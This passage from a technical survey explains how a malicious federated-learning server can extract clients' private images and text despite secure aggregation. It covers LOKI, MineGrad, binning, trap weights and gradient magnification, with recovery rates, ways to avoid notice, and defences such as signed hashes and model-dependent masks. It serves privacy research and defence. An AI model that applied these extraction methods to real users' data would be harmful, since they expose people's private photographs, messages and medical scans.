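Clients are unlikely to notice this attack from their own models. The non-target clients lose one channel in one layer, which hardly affects performance. Honest gradients also contain more zeros as training goes on, so two extra zeros do not stand out. The target's model changes more, but the server can limit the effect on performance by training the detector together with the original task. The clearest evidence of the attack is that clients hold different parameters, but they can discover this only by comparing their parameters, for example through authentication codes as in *Setup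 Once, Secure Always* (2025).

### Giving every client its own place in the sum

A server that can reserve a few parameters for each of several clients can also reserve enough for whole images. *LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses this to read images from an entire cohort in one round. The server adds a convolutional layer followed by two fully connected layers at the start of the network.

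A convolutional layer slides small filters, called *kernels*, across an image, and each kernel produces one output channel. A kernel with a single 1 at its centre and zeros elsewhere copies one colour channel of the image, so three such kernels can copy a full-colour image. For 100 clients, the server creates 300 kernels and activates a different three for each client. For example, client 1's images pass through kernels 1 to 3, and client 2's through kernels 4 to 6. Each client's other channels carry zeros.

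In the next layer, the gradient of a weight is proportional to the value that arrives through it. Weights attached to an empty channel therefore get a gradient of zero. With three clients, whose gradients in their own channels are g₁, g₂ and g₃, the sum looks like this:

| | Weights from channels 1–3 | Weights from channels 4–6 | Weights from channels 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | g₁ | 0 | 0 |
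| Client 2 | 0 | g₂ | 0 |
| Client 3 | 0 | 0 | g₃ |
| Sum | g₁ | g₂ | g₃ |

The addition has mixed nothing, and the server can read each client's gradient from its own columns.

The server still has to separate the images within each client's gradient. It does this by making each neuron of the first fully connected layer respond to a narrow range of average brightness, a technique called binning. If only one of a client's images falls in a neuron's range, the neuron's weight gradient is a multiple of that image. An attacker would normally find the right scale by dividing by the bias gradient, but here all the clients share the biases, so aggregation mixes their bias gradients. Zhao and colleagues instead scale each image so that its brightest pixel has the value 1. The recovered image is clear, though it may be slightly too bright.

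FedAvg complicates the attack because several images may activate the same neuron in successive local steps. Zhao and colleagues multiply the copied image's values by some factor and divide the following weights by the same factor. The neuron's response to the first image stays the same, but a training step now changes the small weights by a relatively large amount, so after one image has activated the neuron, later ones usually don't. In one test, this raised the share of recovered images from 73% with no scaling to 85% with a factor of 500.

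In the main experiment, 100 clients each trained on 64 images for five passes in batches of 8. The server recovered 5,290 of the 6,400 CIFAR-100 images, or 83%, from the summed client updates of a single FedAvg round. It recovered 81% of the images for Tiny ImageNet and 77% for MNIST. An image counted as recovered only if it alone had activated its neuron and its reconstruction scored above 0.5 on a standard similarity measure.

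The best earlier method used model inconsistency to isolate one client and recovered 50 of that client's 64 CIFAR-100 images. This is nearly as good as LOKI's result per client, but LOKI reads all 100 clients at once. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024), by other researchers, also tested LOKI under FedAvg. LOKI outperformed the other existing methods, but the paper's new attack did better.

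The server can start with a rough guess of how bright the clients' images are, then adjust each client's brightness ranges after seeing which neurons gave clean images. Zhao and colleagues tried this on medical scans, with each client holding scans of only one class. One round of adjustment increased the number of recovered images by 51% to 62%, depending on the batch size.

LOKI leaves far more evidence than the canary-gradient attack. For 100 clients with 64 small images each, the extra layers contain about 80 million parameters, roughly three times as many as in ResNet-50, the network used in the experiment. About 98% of them are zero, so the server can compress the download, but every client still receives a model with a large and odd-looking front end. Zhao and colleagues argue that phones lack the computing power for a thorough inspection. The server could also hide the attack deeper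 in a network that already has convolutional and fully connected layers, with some loss of image resolution.

Client software with a fixed architecture would reject the layers that LOKI adds. Pasquini and colleagues object to an earlier attack because it adds a layer at the start of the network, which they consider unworkable in typical image applications. *No More Guessing* (2026), which describes a later attack by a malicious server, also rules out changes to the architecture. LOKI is therefore most dangerous where the server supplies the architecture along with the parameters. Gradient suppression exposes only one client per round but works on almost any architecture.

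Zhao and colleagues also describe a version of LOKI that sends every client the same model, so clients that compared their models would find no difference. This version recovers slightly fewer images, needs extra layers about twice as large, and cannot link an image to the client it came from.

### Silencing clients during fine-tuning

Organisations often adapt a large pretrained model instead of training one from scratch. A popular method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Clients leave the pretrained weights W fixed and train only two thin matrices, A and B, whose product they add to W:

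W(new) = W + B·A

Clients send gradients for A and B only. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) shows that a server can silence clients here too, by setting both matrices to zero. When A is zero, changing B leaves their product at zero, and vice versa, so both gradients are zero. The server does not need ReLU or any other particular activation function. Some researchers expected that sending only these gradients would improve privacy, because the server sees far fewer numbers.

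The target receives non-zero matrices and, before training starts, a poisoned pretrained model. The server designs the matrices and the model so that the gradient of each column of B consists almost entirely of one token (a word or part of a word) from the target's text. In the experiment B had four columns, so each block of the network could reveal four tokens. The server used blocks 1 to 4 for one client and blocks 5 to 8 for another, and it recovered 16 tokens from each client from the same sum. As in LOKI, the two clients' gradients occupied separate places.

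Sami and colleagues tested the attack on RoBERTa, a language model, using questions from Yahoo Answers. The server recovered every token from texts of 16 tokens and about 80% of the tokens from texts of 32 tokens. The results were identical for cohorts of 25, 50, 75 and 100 clients, as expected if the other clients contribute only zeros.

A client can easily spot this attack by checking the matrices it receives. LoRA training normally starts with only one of the two matrices at zero, so a pair of zero matrices is suspicious. The poisoned model may also perform poorly at its task, but Sami and colleagues point out that the user may never see the results, because training usually runs in the background, often at night while a phone is charging. The attack failed when clients clipped their gradients, which limits how large they can be. However, clipping leaves a zero gradient at zero, so it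 prevents this particular way of reading the text but does not stop the server from isolating a client.

### The loss of anonymity

If the server in a canary-gradient attack sent every client the same detector, it would learn only that someone in the cohort had the photograph. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) describes an attack that can recover all the clients' data under secure aggregation, given enough rounds, but cannot necessarily link it to particular clients, which helps protect those whose data includes a medical record or a compromising photograph.

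Model inconsistency, in which the server sends different models to different clients, removes the anonymity that secure aggregation gives each client. In gradient suppression, the server chooses the client whose update it receives, and in LOKI, an image's position in the sum identifies its owner. The server can then pick out valuable clients and target them in later rounds.

Zhao and colleagues consider secure shuffling, which passes messages on without revealing their senders, but a LOKI update still identifies its sender because the server gave each client different kernels. Pasquini and colleagues note that if clients add enough noise, it may blur the target's data, but the server still knows whom any remaining information is about.

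### Withholding entries with too few contributors

*Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024) surveys malicious-server attacks. In most of them, the server creates sparse or isolated gradients, so some entries of the sum depend on a single client. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) proposes withholding exactly these entries.

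In their protocol, each client adds an extra mask wherever its update is not zero and reports those positions. A group of helper devices removes the extra masks only at positions where at least t clients have contributed. If up to c clients may collude with the server, the helpers require t + c contributors. The server gains nothing by lying about the positions, because the helpers would then return masks that do not match those in the sum.

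This blocks the basic form of gradient suppression wherever the extra masks apply, without anyone having to inspect the model. It also works in systems that send clients different models for legitimate reasons, such as personalised training. But Suimon and colleagues apply the extra masks only to selected fully connected layers to save time and bandwidth, so a server could still isolate the target's gradient in the convolutional layers, which hold most of the parameters in many image networks.

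The protocol also counts contributions without measuring their size. If a server sent well-trained models to the other clients, they would return small but non-zero values. These could meet the required count while the target's values still dominated the sum.

The canary-gradient attack also works against this protocol. The server needs to know only whether the target's entries for ξ are zero, and the protocol reveals this for every client. Suimon and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not prevent this kind of inference and leave preventing it to future work.

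## What can a server learn when every client gets the same model?

If the clients compare the parameters they received and find no difference, the server can no longer suppress every update except its target's, but it still chooses the parameters. In the one-parameter example, this choice let it learn only two totals. A real network has thousands of neurons, and the server can set each one to respond to different examples. The examples then affect different parts of the update, so adding up the clients' updates does not fully mix the examples' contributions.

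### How a linear layer gives away its input

When only one example x activates a ReLU neuron, dividing the neuron's weight gradient, c·x, by its bias gradient, c, gives x. Both gradients follow from the chain rule, because the neuron computes z = w·x + b and c is the derivative of the loss with respect to z. If m examples activate the neuron, their gradients add up, and the same division gives only a weighted average of the inputs:

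(c₁·x₁ + c₂·x₂ + … + cₘ·xₘ) / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)

Under FedSGD, the calculation is the same whether the m examples are in one client's batch or come from m different clients, because secure aggregation adds the clients' gradients just as a client adds the gradients of its own examples. The server therefore tries to choose weights that separate as many examples as possible across the whole cohort.

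### Sorting images by brightness

*Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) introduced the binning method that LOKI later used. Every neuron in the layer measures the same property of an image, such as its average brightness, and only the biases differ. A neuron with a bias of −0.4, for example, is active only for images brighter than 0.4.

For example, suppose three images, A, B and C, have brightnesses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and three neurons have cut-offs of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. The images produce derivatives a, b and c, respectively.

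| Cut-off | Active for | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A, B and C | a·A + b·B + c·C | a + b + c |
| 0.4 | B and C | b·B + c·C | b + c |
| 0.6 | C | c·C | c |

The last row gives C directly. Subtracting the last row from the middle one leaves b·B and b, and dividing the first by the second gives B. Subtracting the middle row from the first leaves a·A and a, which give A in the same way. The subtraction works only if an image produces the same derivative in every neuron it activates. The server ensures this by giving all these neurons identical connections to the next layer, as Zhao and colleagues explain in the LOKI paper.

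The server only needs to know in advance roughly how brightness varies among the images, which it can estimate from a small public collection. It then spaces the cut-offs so that an image's brightness is equally likely to fall between any two neighbouring ones. Any weighted sum of the input's entries can replace brightness, so the method also works on text and tables.

In one experiment, Fowl and colleagues placed a layer with 128 such bins in front of ResNet-18, an image classifier, and recovered almost perfect copies of most of the photographs in a batch of 64. Two bins, one narrow and one covering everything else, are enough to recover a single image. With two bins, they extracted one photograph from a gradient averaged over 16,384 photographs, and the extra layer made the network only about 1% larger.

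If a network already has a large linear layer near its input, the server needs to change only the parameters. It can also let the layer train normally for many rounds and send the crafted values only when it attacks.

### Four neurons for every image

Binning fails for an image that shares its bin with another. If n images fall independently into k equally likely bins, the chance that a given image has a bin to itself is

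(1 − 1/k)ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ e^(−n/k)

Suppose 100 clients each use 64 images, so the sum covers 6,400 images. A layer of 256 neurons would work well for one client, but here it averages 25 images per neuron, and the chance that a given image shares its neuron with no other image falls to about one in 70 billion. With 25,600 neurons, or four per image, the chance rises to e^(−1/4), or about 78%.

In *The Resource Problem of Using Linear Layer Leakage Attack in Federated Learning*, Zhao, Elkordy and colleagues (2023) measured almost exactly this rate on aggregated updates. With 100 clients and 25,600 units, binning recovered 77.2% of the images. With 1,000 clients, 64,000 images and a layer ten times as large, it recovered 76.5%. Secure aggregation therefore sets no fixed limit on how many clients the server can attack at once, but it increases the resources the attack needs.

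The attack enlarges the model because the recovered images have to fit into the gradient. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so each neuron that holds one needs 3,072 weights, and a second layer of the same size has to convert the output back to the format used by the rest of the network. This adds about 600 megabytes to a model for 100 clients and about 6 gigabytes for 1,000. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, takes up less than 100 megabytes. With photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, even 100 clients would require 38 gigabytes. No phone could take part with a model that large, though the server can recover shrunken copies of the images instead. Small groups are in more danger, since by the same arithmetic, attacking five organisations that each use 64 small images adds only about 30 megabytes.

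These figures are for FedSGD. Under FedAvg, the neurons' weights change between local steps, so neighbouring neurons no longer match and the subtraction fails. Fowl and colleagues avoid this with an activation function that is flat outside a narrow range, so that each image affects only one neuron. In the LOKI paper, Zhao and colleagues show why this version does not scale. Dividing the same range of brightness into more bins makes each bin narrower, and the weights have to grow as the bins shrink. Eventually the weights are so large that 32-bit arithmetic rounds away the clients' small changes.

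### Neurons that rarely respond

*When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) describes *trap weights*, a method meant to produce neurons that respond to a single example, so that no subtraction is needed. For each neuron, the server sets a random half of the weights to random negative values. The other half get a shuffled copy of those values, made positive and scaled by a factor slightly below 1. On most images the negative half outweighs the positive half and the neuron stays inactive. It responds only when an image is bright where the positive weights are. Each neuron has its own random arrangement, so different neurons tend to pick out different images.

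The best factor depends on the data. It was 0.99 for ImageNet photographs, a value that leaves the weights looking much like ordinary random ones. For handwritten digits it was 0.7, because their many black pixels contribute nothing to either half. The server can tune the factor on a few similar images. If the network begins with convolutional layers, the server sets them to pass the image through unchanged.

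With 1,000 neurons and one batch of 100 examples, trap weights exposed exact copies of 46% of ImageNet photographs, 54% of handwritten digits and 65% of film reviews. Ordinary random weights exposed 22% of the photographs, so part of this leak occurs even when the server is honest.

Aggregation makes this attack much less effective. When Boenisch and colleagues averaged the gradients of 20 batches of 100 digits, as a sum over 20 clients would, the share of exact copies fell to 2%. They conclude that the server must extract the data before averaging, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. Zhao and colleagues found that the recovery rate of trap weights falls as clients join, even if the layer's neuron count grows in proportion.

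*Cutting Through Privacy* offers a geometric explanation. A neuron divides the possible inputs with a flat boundary, called a *hyperplane*, and is active on one side of it. One boundary can separate an example from all the others only if the example lies on the outer surface of the cloud of data. Among the three images above, a single cut-off on brightness can separate A or C from the rest but not B, which is why binning subtracts one neuron from another. The paper proves for several kinds of random data that the share of examples on the surface shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows. This happens sooner when each example has fewer entries, so trap weights do worst on tables with few columns.

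### Amplifying one example

The attacks described so far need a suitable linear layer that takes the image itself as input. *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that changes only the last layer of a classifier, so it can be used on almost any architecture. The attack makes the gradients of all examples but one so small that the sum of all the gradients is nearly the gradient of that one example.

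The last layer computes a score for each class from the features that the earlier layers have extracted, and turns the scores into probabilities. With the usual loss function, the gradient that an image sends back to the earlier layers is the sum, over all classes j, of

(pⱼ − yⱼ)·Wⱼ

Here pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j, yⱼ is 1 for the image's true class and 0 otherwise, and Wⱼ is the row of weights for class j. Suppose the server is targeting pictures of fish. It sets every row except the one for fish to zero, so only the fish term remains. It also gives all the other classes a large bias, so that the predicted probability of fish is close to 0 for every image. The gradient passed back is then about −W(fish) for each fish image and almost zero for the rest. If the cohort holds only one picture of a fish, this is enough to isolate that picture's contribution.

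If there are several fish, the server uses a second method to choose between them. It picks one feature, f, and makes the score for fish β·(f − θ), with a large β and a score of 0 for every other class. A fish with f above the cut-off θ gets a probability close to 1, so its gradient vanishes, while a fish with f below θ gets a probability close to 0 and keeps its full gradient. To single out one fish, the server needs exactly one below the cut-off. Pictures of other things can spoil the result if they also have f above θ, so the server needs a feature that separates fish from other pictures. Wen and colleagues found that suitable features emerge naturally in later rounds of training.

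If each client takes part only once, the server has to guess θ from what it has learned about other clients. If a client has M images and each has a 1/M chance of having a feature value below θ, the chance that exactly one does is (1 − 1/M)^(M−1), which never drops below about 37%. In tests on users with ten images of the same class, the attack isolated exactly one image in 39% of cases. If the same clients return in every round, the server can instead search by halving, repeatedly moving θ to the average feature value of the remaining images, which it can calculate from the last layer's gradients. Isolating one image out of 256 took eight rounds on average.

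Wen and colleagues ran these tests on individual users' batches. The same mathematics applies to a sum over many clients, where M is now the number of fish in the whole cohort. The server still gets only one image's gradient at a time, and it can reconstruct that image only approximately, by search. Images with extreme feature values are isolated first, so people with unusual data are at greatest risk.

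Geminio, a later attack, also makes chosen examples dominate the gradient, and it lets the server describe those examples in words. It uses a model trained on images and their captions to find parameters under which only images matching the description produce large gradients.

### Recovering features instead of pixels

*Scale-MIA* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies binning without adding any layers. Most image classifiers first reduce an image to a short list of features, then pass these through linear layers. The server sets up bins in the first linear layer, so the sum of the updates gives it the features of each image that has a bin to itself. To be able to turn features back into images, the server collects images similar to the clients' in advance and trains an encoder to compress them and a decoder to restore them. It sends the encoder to the clients as the first part of the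 model.

Scale-MIA was designed to attack aggregated updates. With eight clients and a layer of 1,024 neurons, it recovered recognisable versions of 93% of the images when the clients used 64 small photographs between them, 71% when they used 512 and 48% when they used 1,024. The recovery rate hardly changed when Shi and colleagues spread a fixed total of 300 images over 5 to 30 clients, so the protection comes mainly from the number of images in the sum. Under FedAvg with five local steps, the attack still recovered 91% of 64 images and 45% of 1,024.

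The attack's weak point is its decoder, which works less well when its training images differ from the clients' images. When they were of the same kind, 500 images, 1% of the training data, were enough. A decoder trained on pictures of one butterfly species recovered 79% of 256 images of another species, but only 47% when the clients had pictures of frogs. The attack also needs a network with two linear layers in a row, which some modern designs lack.

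SEER, the attack in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2023), also relies on a trained encoder and decoder. According to *Cutting Through Privacy*, it produces high-quality images but needs auxiliary data too, and its recovery rate is only about half for batches of 512.

### Searching over many rounds

The attack in *Cutting Through Privacy* needs no such data. Like binning, it sorts examples along one direction and subtracts the gradients of neighbouring neurons. But the direction is random, and the server has to find where the examples lie along it by trial. In the first round, the server spaces the neurons' cut-offs evenly, then divides each neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient. If two neighbouring neurons give the same result, no example lies between their cut-offs. If the results differ, the server places new cut-offs in that gap in the next round, and it continues until each gap holds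 a single example. To keep results comparable across rounds, the server sets the last layer so that the network gives every class nearly the same probability. Each example then contributes the same amount in every round in which it activates a neuron.

The tests used a single client that computed its gradient on all its data in every round. With 1,000 neurons, the attack recovered every ImageNet batch completely within 10 rounds. On 4,096 records from phone motion sensors, it recovered 71% after 10 rounds and 99.98% after 50. Trap weights recovered about 2% in 50 rounds.

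Under secure aggregation, the server would treat the whole cohort's data as one large batch. This is sound in principle, but it requires the same clients to return with the same data for dozens of rounds. A group of hospitals that trains on complete datasets might meet that condition, but phones would not, because each round has a new cohort and new random batches.

### Whose data is it?

When every client trains the same model in the same way, the sum does not show who contributed what. If two clients exchanged their datasets before the round, their updates would change places and the total would stay the same:

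U(θ, D₁) + U(θ, D₂) = U(θ, D₂) + U(θ, D₁)

When every client gets the same model, no choice of θ lets the server tell which client a recovered example came from. Fowl and colleagues therefore say that their attack reduces secure aggregation to secure shuffling, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for Scale-MIA. LOKI removes this anonymity by sending different models to different clients.

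This protection fails when the data identifies its owner. The photograph that Fowl and colleagues extracted from 16,384 showed a minibus with a legible number plate, which they blanked out before publication. Text messages often contain names, and a medical scan may show which hospital's equipment produced it. Even without such clues, a small cohort offers little protection, since with three hospitals the server can guess the owner correctly a third of the time.

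The server can also use repeated rounds to work out whose data it has recovered. If it recovers the same photograph from several sums and only client 7 took part in all of those rounds, the photograph is probably client 7's. This requires only a record of who took part in each round, which the server has in the standard protocol.

### Comparing sums from different rounds

As the one-parameter example showed, sums over changing cohorts can reveal individual updates without any crafted parameters, but only approximately if the model changes between rounds. To see where the error comes from, suppose clients 1 to 100 take part in one round and clients 1 to 99 in the next. Write uᵢ for client i's update in the first round and uᵢ′ for its update in the second. Subtracting the second sum from the first gives

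u₁₀₀ + (u₁ − u₁′) + (u₂ − u₂′) + … + (u₉₉ − u₉₉′)

In honest training, the differences in brackets may become small once the model has nearly converged. A malicious server can remove them by sending everyone the same parameters in both rounds. The result is exact if clients compute their gradients on all their data. If they draw a new random batch each time, 99 small differences remain and may obscure the target.

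The server can sometimes recover one client's update even when the cohorts differ by more than one client. Consider a table with a row for each round and a column for each client, where an entry is 1 if the client took part in that round and 0 otherwise. The server can recover client i's update if some weighted combination of the rows has a 1 in column i and 0 everywhere else. With randomly chosen cohorts, this is usually possible once there are about as many rounds as clients.

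Lam and colleagues' *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) shows how a server without this table can reconstruct it from the sums, using side information about clients' participation, and then separate the updates. Zhao and colleagues point out that ordinary federated learning does not require the server to have this side information, and that the method can take hundreds or thousands of rounds. Once the server has recovered the updates, it must still extract data from them by search, which works less well for large batches.

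Rules for choosing cohorts can prevent both forms of the attack. One rule, proposed by So and colleagues (2021), is to select clients in fixed groups. Suppose six clients form the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, and every cohort consists of two complete pairs. The server can work out each pair's total by comparing rounds, but no combination of sums can separate client 1 from client 2, because they always appear together. Groups of 50 would hide each client among 49 others. In a very large population, it is simpler to let each client take part only once.

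Fixed groups are awkward in practice. All members must be available at the same time, and if one drops out, the protocol must exclude the whole group to keep an incomplete one out of the sum. Someone other than the server must also enforce the rule. Fixed groups don't protect against binning, which can extract individual images from a single sum.

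## How can clients check that they received the right model?

In an honest round, every client holds the same parameters, which are computed from earlier rounds by a fixed rule. Clients can check these two facts separately. By comparing their models, they can find out whether the server has sent different versions, as gradient suppression requires. But comparison can't detect a crafted model that the server sends to everyone. To rule that out, clients have to trace the model back to the sums of earlier rounds, which takes far more work and still leaves the server some choices.

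### Comparing signed hashes

Pasquini and colleagues propose that each client send a hash of its model to all the others and continue only if the hashes agree. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, typically 32 bytes, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two files that share one. Clients have no direct connection to each other, so the hashes travel through the server, which could replace each one with the hash the recipient expects. Each client therefore signs its hash, and the others check the signature against its registered key. This requires a trusted directory of keys, which the protocols of Bonawitz, Bell and their colleagues need anyway.

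If each hash carries a 64-byte signature, a client in a cohort of 1,000 downloads less than 100 kilobytes. The delay matters more, because comparing hashes can add a round of messages, during which phones may disconnect. If clients exchange new keys in every training round, they can send the hashes in the same messages. Protocols that reuse keys have no key exchange in later training rounds, so the comparison needs a separate round of messages.

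Some clients will drop out before sending a hash, so the others cannot require one from everyone. They could instead require t signed hashes that match their own. If t meets the condition that Bonawitz and colleagues set for lists of dropouts, two different models cannot both collect that many. A client with an unusual model then sees too few matches and leaves before sending an update.

The hash has to cover more than the parameters. Suppose all clients receive the same θ, but the server tells everyone except the target to train with a learning rate of 0. Under FedAvg, those clients return θ unchanged, and the server recovers the target's update as in gradient suppression. Under FedSGD, the server could get the same result by telling those clients to multiply their loss function by 0. Unless the client software fixes these settings, clients need to hash them along with the parameters. The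 hash also needs to include the round number so that the server cannot reuse old signatures.

### Masks that depend on the model

The other remedy from Pasquini and colleagues needs no extra messages. Clients i and j normally expand their shared seed sᵢⱼ into a mask. Here, client i instead computes the mask from both the seed and the model it received, θᵢ, as F(sᵢⱼ, θᵢ), where F is a pseudorandom function. If both clients received the same model, they compute the same mask and it cancels out; otherwise their masks are unrelated and do not cancel.

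In the earlier example, three clients with inputs 5, 2 and 9 sent the masked values 62, 23 and 31. If the server gives client 3 a different model, client 3 derives the masks 88 and 5 from it instead of 17 and 61.

| Client | Input | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | + 40 + 17 | 62 |
| 2 | 2 | − 40 + 61 | 23 |
| 3 | 9 | − 88 − 5 | −84, which is 16 modulo 100 |

The server adds 62, 23 and 16, gets 101 and keeps 1, while the true sum is 16. To correct the error it would need to know (17 − 88) + (61 − 5) = −15, which it cannot calculate without the seeds. In a real update, every entry gets its own random error. (A different model would also change client 3's input, but the masks hide any input equally well.)

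Unlike a comparison of hashes, this defence does not alert clients to an attack. The server gets a useless sum, but it can try something else in the next round. The defence also makes honest training more fragile, since a single client with a damaged download spoils the sum for everyone. A malicious client could do this deliberately, but it can already spoil the sum by submitting absurd values.

The server can still handle dropouts. If client 3 disappears, the server recovers the seeds s₁₃ and s₂₃ in the usual way and computes the leftover masks from them and the models it sent to clients 1 and 2. It can remove any mask between a remaining client and a lost one this way, whatever models the two held. It cannot remove a mask between two clients that both remain in the sum, and at least t clients must remain. All honest clients whose inputs reach the sum must therefore hold the same model.

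### Flamingo and sparse networks

Model-dependent masks work only if clients with different models are linked by a mask, which is always true when every client shares a mask with every other. If each client has only a few neighbours, the honest clients could split into groups with no masks between them, and the server could send each group a different model. The protocol of Bell and colleagues already allows a malicious server to obtain two partial sums from a cohort of 5,000, and the server could presumably use a different model for each. Each group would still contain many clients, so this would not isolate one person, but clients could no longer be sure that they all received the same model.

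Flamingo, the protocol of Ma and colleagues, guards against such splits. A small group of randomly chosen clients, the *decryptors*, helps the server remove leftover masks. Before doing so, the decryptors agree on which clients dropped out and check that the remaining clients form one connected network, each with enough remaining neighbours. If a fifth of all clients are corrupt, the chance that all of a client's neighbours are corrupt is less than one in a trillion when it has 18 of them. A public source of randomness determines which clients are linked, so the server cannot choose the links itself. The protocol requires that fewer than a third of the decryptors be corrupt or offline.

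Flamingo can also bind masks to the model with almost no overhead. Each pair of clients holds a long-term secret and uses it to derive a new seed for every round. Ma and colleagues suggest that clients append the hash of the model they received to this seed before expanding it into a mask. When a client drops out, the decryptors help the server recover the seed for that round, and the server appends the hash itself.

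These defences have little formal support. Pasquini and colleagues present both their remedies informally. Flamingo's security theorem takes each client's input as given and does not mention the model the client used to compute it.

### When clients hold different models for good reasons

In asynchronous federated learning, the server does not wait for slow clients, so one sum may combine updates computed from the models of rounds 10, 11 and 12. Masks tied to the model would then fail to cancel, and the sum would be noise. Pasquini and colleagues regard this case as an open problem. The server could compute a separate sum for each version of the model, but each sum would need enough clients to hide their individual updates, so fast clients would have to wait again.

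In personalised training, clients share some layers of the network and keep their own versions of the rest. They can make their masks depend only on the shared layers, but this is safe only if the server does not supply the personal ones. If the server sets the weights of one client's personal last layer to zero, the shared layers before it get no gradient, so that client's update to them is zero even though its shared layers match everyone else's. Clients can prevent this by creating, storing and training their personal layers themselves.

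In one-shot protocols such as *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024), clients have no later message in which to compare hashes, and no pairwise masks that they could tie to a model. A committee could compare the hashes instead. Each client would attach the hash of its model to its contribution in a way that the server could not alter, and the committee would refuse to help sum contributions with different hashes. This might suit *DisAgg*, in which a small committee of clients does the adding. Willow's committee sees only a sum of keys, so the separate verifiers who already check for duplicates would have to compare the hashes.

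*RLSA-PFL* (Sultan, Bo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Setup Once, Secure Always*, makes such a comparison part of the protocol. It places a few intermediate servers, which cloud companies might run, between the clients and the main server. Each client splits its update into one share per intermediate server, using random numbers that cancel only when all the shares are added. For example, an update of 9 could become shares of 13, 33 and 63, which add up to 109, or 9 modulo 100. Each intermediate server adds the shares it receives from all clients, and the main server combines the results into a new model θ.

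The main server then draws a random key s and uses it to compute a message authentication code, a short tag that depends on both the key and the model. It sends the tag and H(θ) + s, where H is a hash function and θ is the model, to the clients through the intermediate servers. Each client subtracts the hash of its own model to get s, recomputes the tag and checks that it matches. A client with a different model gets the wrong key, so the tag does not match and the client stops taking part. Each client also compares the tags it received through different intermediate servers.

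This works if at least one intermediate server and two clients are honest. The honest server gives everyone the same tag, so the main server cannot prepare a separate tag for each version of the model. Clients can join at any round, whereas Flamingo, as Sultan and colleagues point out, has to know the participants before training starts. However, all the servers have to stay online. The choice of authentication code also matters, because the main server picks the key. The usual security definition assumes the key is secret, and with some fast codes, someone who chooses the key can find two messages with the same tag.

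### Checking the sum

With any of these methods, the server can still send the same crafted model to every client. To rule this out, clients have to check that the sum is correct and that the server applied the training rule to it.

*Verifiable aggregation* protocols let clients check the sum. *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (Zhang and Yu, 2022) describes VerifyNet (2019) as one of the first. VerifyNet uses a homomorphic hash, which lets anyone calculate the hash of a sum from the hashes of its parts. A simple version hashes a single number x as gˣ, where g is a public element of a mathematical group in which x is hard to recover from gˣ. If the three clients publish g⁵, g² and g⁹, anyone can multiply these to get g¹⁶. If the server reports a sum of 15, the clients compute g¹⁵ and see that it does not match.

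In VerifyNet, the server returns a proof along with the sum, and clients check the proof using homomorphic hashes and pseudorandom functions. A trusted third party gives the clients their keys. The hash requires a slow elliptic-curve operation for every entry of the update, so computing time and traffic grow with the size of the model. VeriFL, from 2020, reduces traffic by having each client commit only to the short hash of its update.

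These hashes contain no randomness, so an attacker can guess an input that has only a few possible values. VeriFL's own author reported this flaw in *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in "VeriFL"* (Guo, 2022). If client 3's input is known to lie between 0 and 20, the attacker computes g⁰ to g²⁰ and finds that g⁹ matches the client's hash. Honest updates normally have far too many possible values for this attack, but the flaw is more serious when the server supplies the model, because the server might craft one that leaves only a few possible updates.

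Guo repairs the protocol by hashing masked inputs:

1. Each client commits to the seeds of its masks.
2. It sends its masked input and the hash of that masked input.
3. The server publishes the masked sum and the hashes, so that clients can check one against the other.
4. The clients open their commitments, and everyone removes the masks from the sum.

A masked input looks random, so an attacker can't discover it by hashing guesses and comparing the results with its hash. The commitments also force colluding clients to fix their inputs before they see the sum. The limits on collusion are the same as in the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues.

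VeriFL's clients can save work by checking several rounds together. Guo's security definition allows the server to deliver a false sum in any of those rounds, as long as the check at the end exposes it. This is acceptable if clients only fear ending up with a bad model, because they can discard it. But a server may need only one round with a crafted model to extract their data, and the check may come after they have sent their updates. To protect privacy, clients have to finish checking a model before they train on it.

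### Protocols that one fake client can defeat

Methods that need less computation often assume that no client colludes with the server. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (Zhou, 2026) uses two servers and a key k that the clients share but keep from the servers. Each client multiplies its input by k to get a tag. If k is 7, the tags for inputs 5, 2 and 9 are 35, 14 and 63. The servers add up the inputs and the tags without seeing any individual input or tag, and clients check that the sum of the tags, 112, equals 7 times the sum of the inputs, 16. For an update with many entries, k is a vector, but the tag is still a single number. With 20,000 parameters, verification took 9.5 milliseconds.

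If one client tells the server that k is 7, the server can add 4 to the sum and 28 to the tag, and the check still passes. Zhou leaves such collusion out of scope. *λ-SecAgg* (2023) adopts the same restriction from VerSA, another verifiable protocol, and notes that most alternatives need helpers who are honest and never drop out. These protocols catch a server that makes mistakes or cheats alone, but they are of little use against one that can register a single Sybil client.

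Several designs have also proved faulty. Zhou reports that other researchers broke the security of VOSA and found problems in VerSA. In *On the Completeness of Verifiable Secure Aggregation in the Presence of Dropouts*, Zarinjouei (2023) found that honest clients in a protocol by Eltaras and colleagues would almost certainly reject a correct sum whenever a client dropped out.

Not all newer secure aggregation protocols include verification. In *NFSA* (2026), a malicious server can return a false sum, and the paper leaves full verifiability to future research. *PRoVeFL* (2026) uses two servers, and if one is honest, it detects a false result from the other.

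### From a correct sum to a correct model

If the server computes the next model by itself, a proof of the sum does not constrain which model it sends. The server can prove that the sum is 16 and then send out any parameters. Pasquini and colleagues therefore consider verifiable aggregation meaningless if only the server updates the model.

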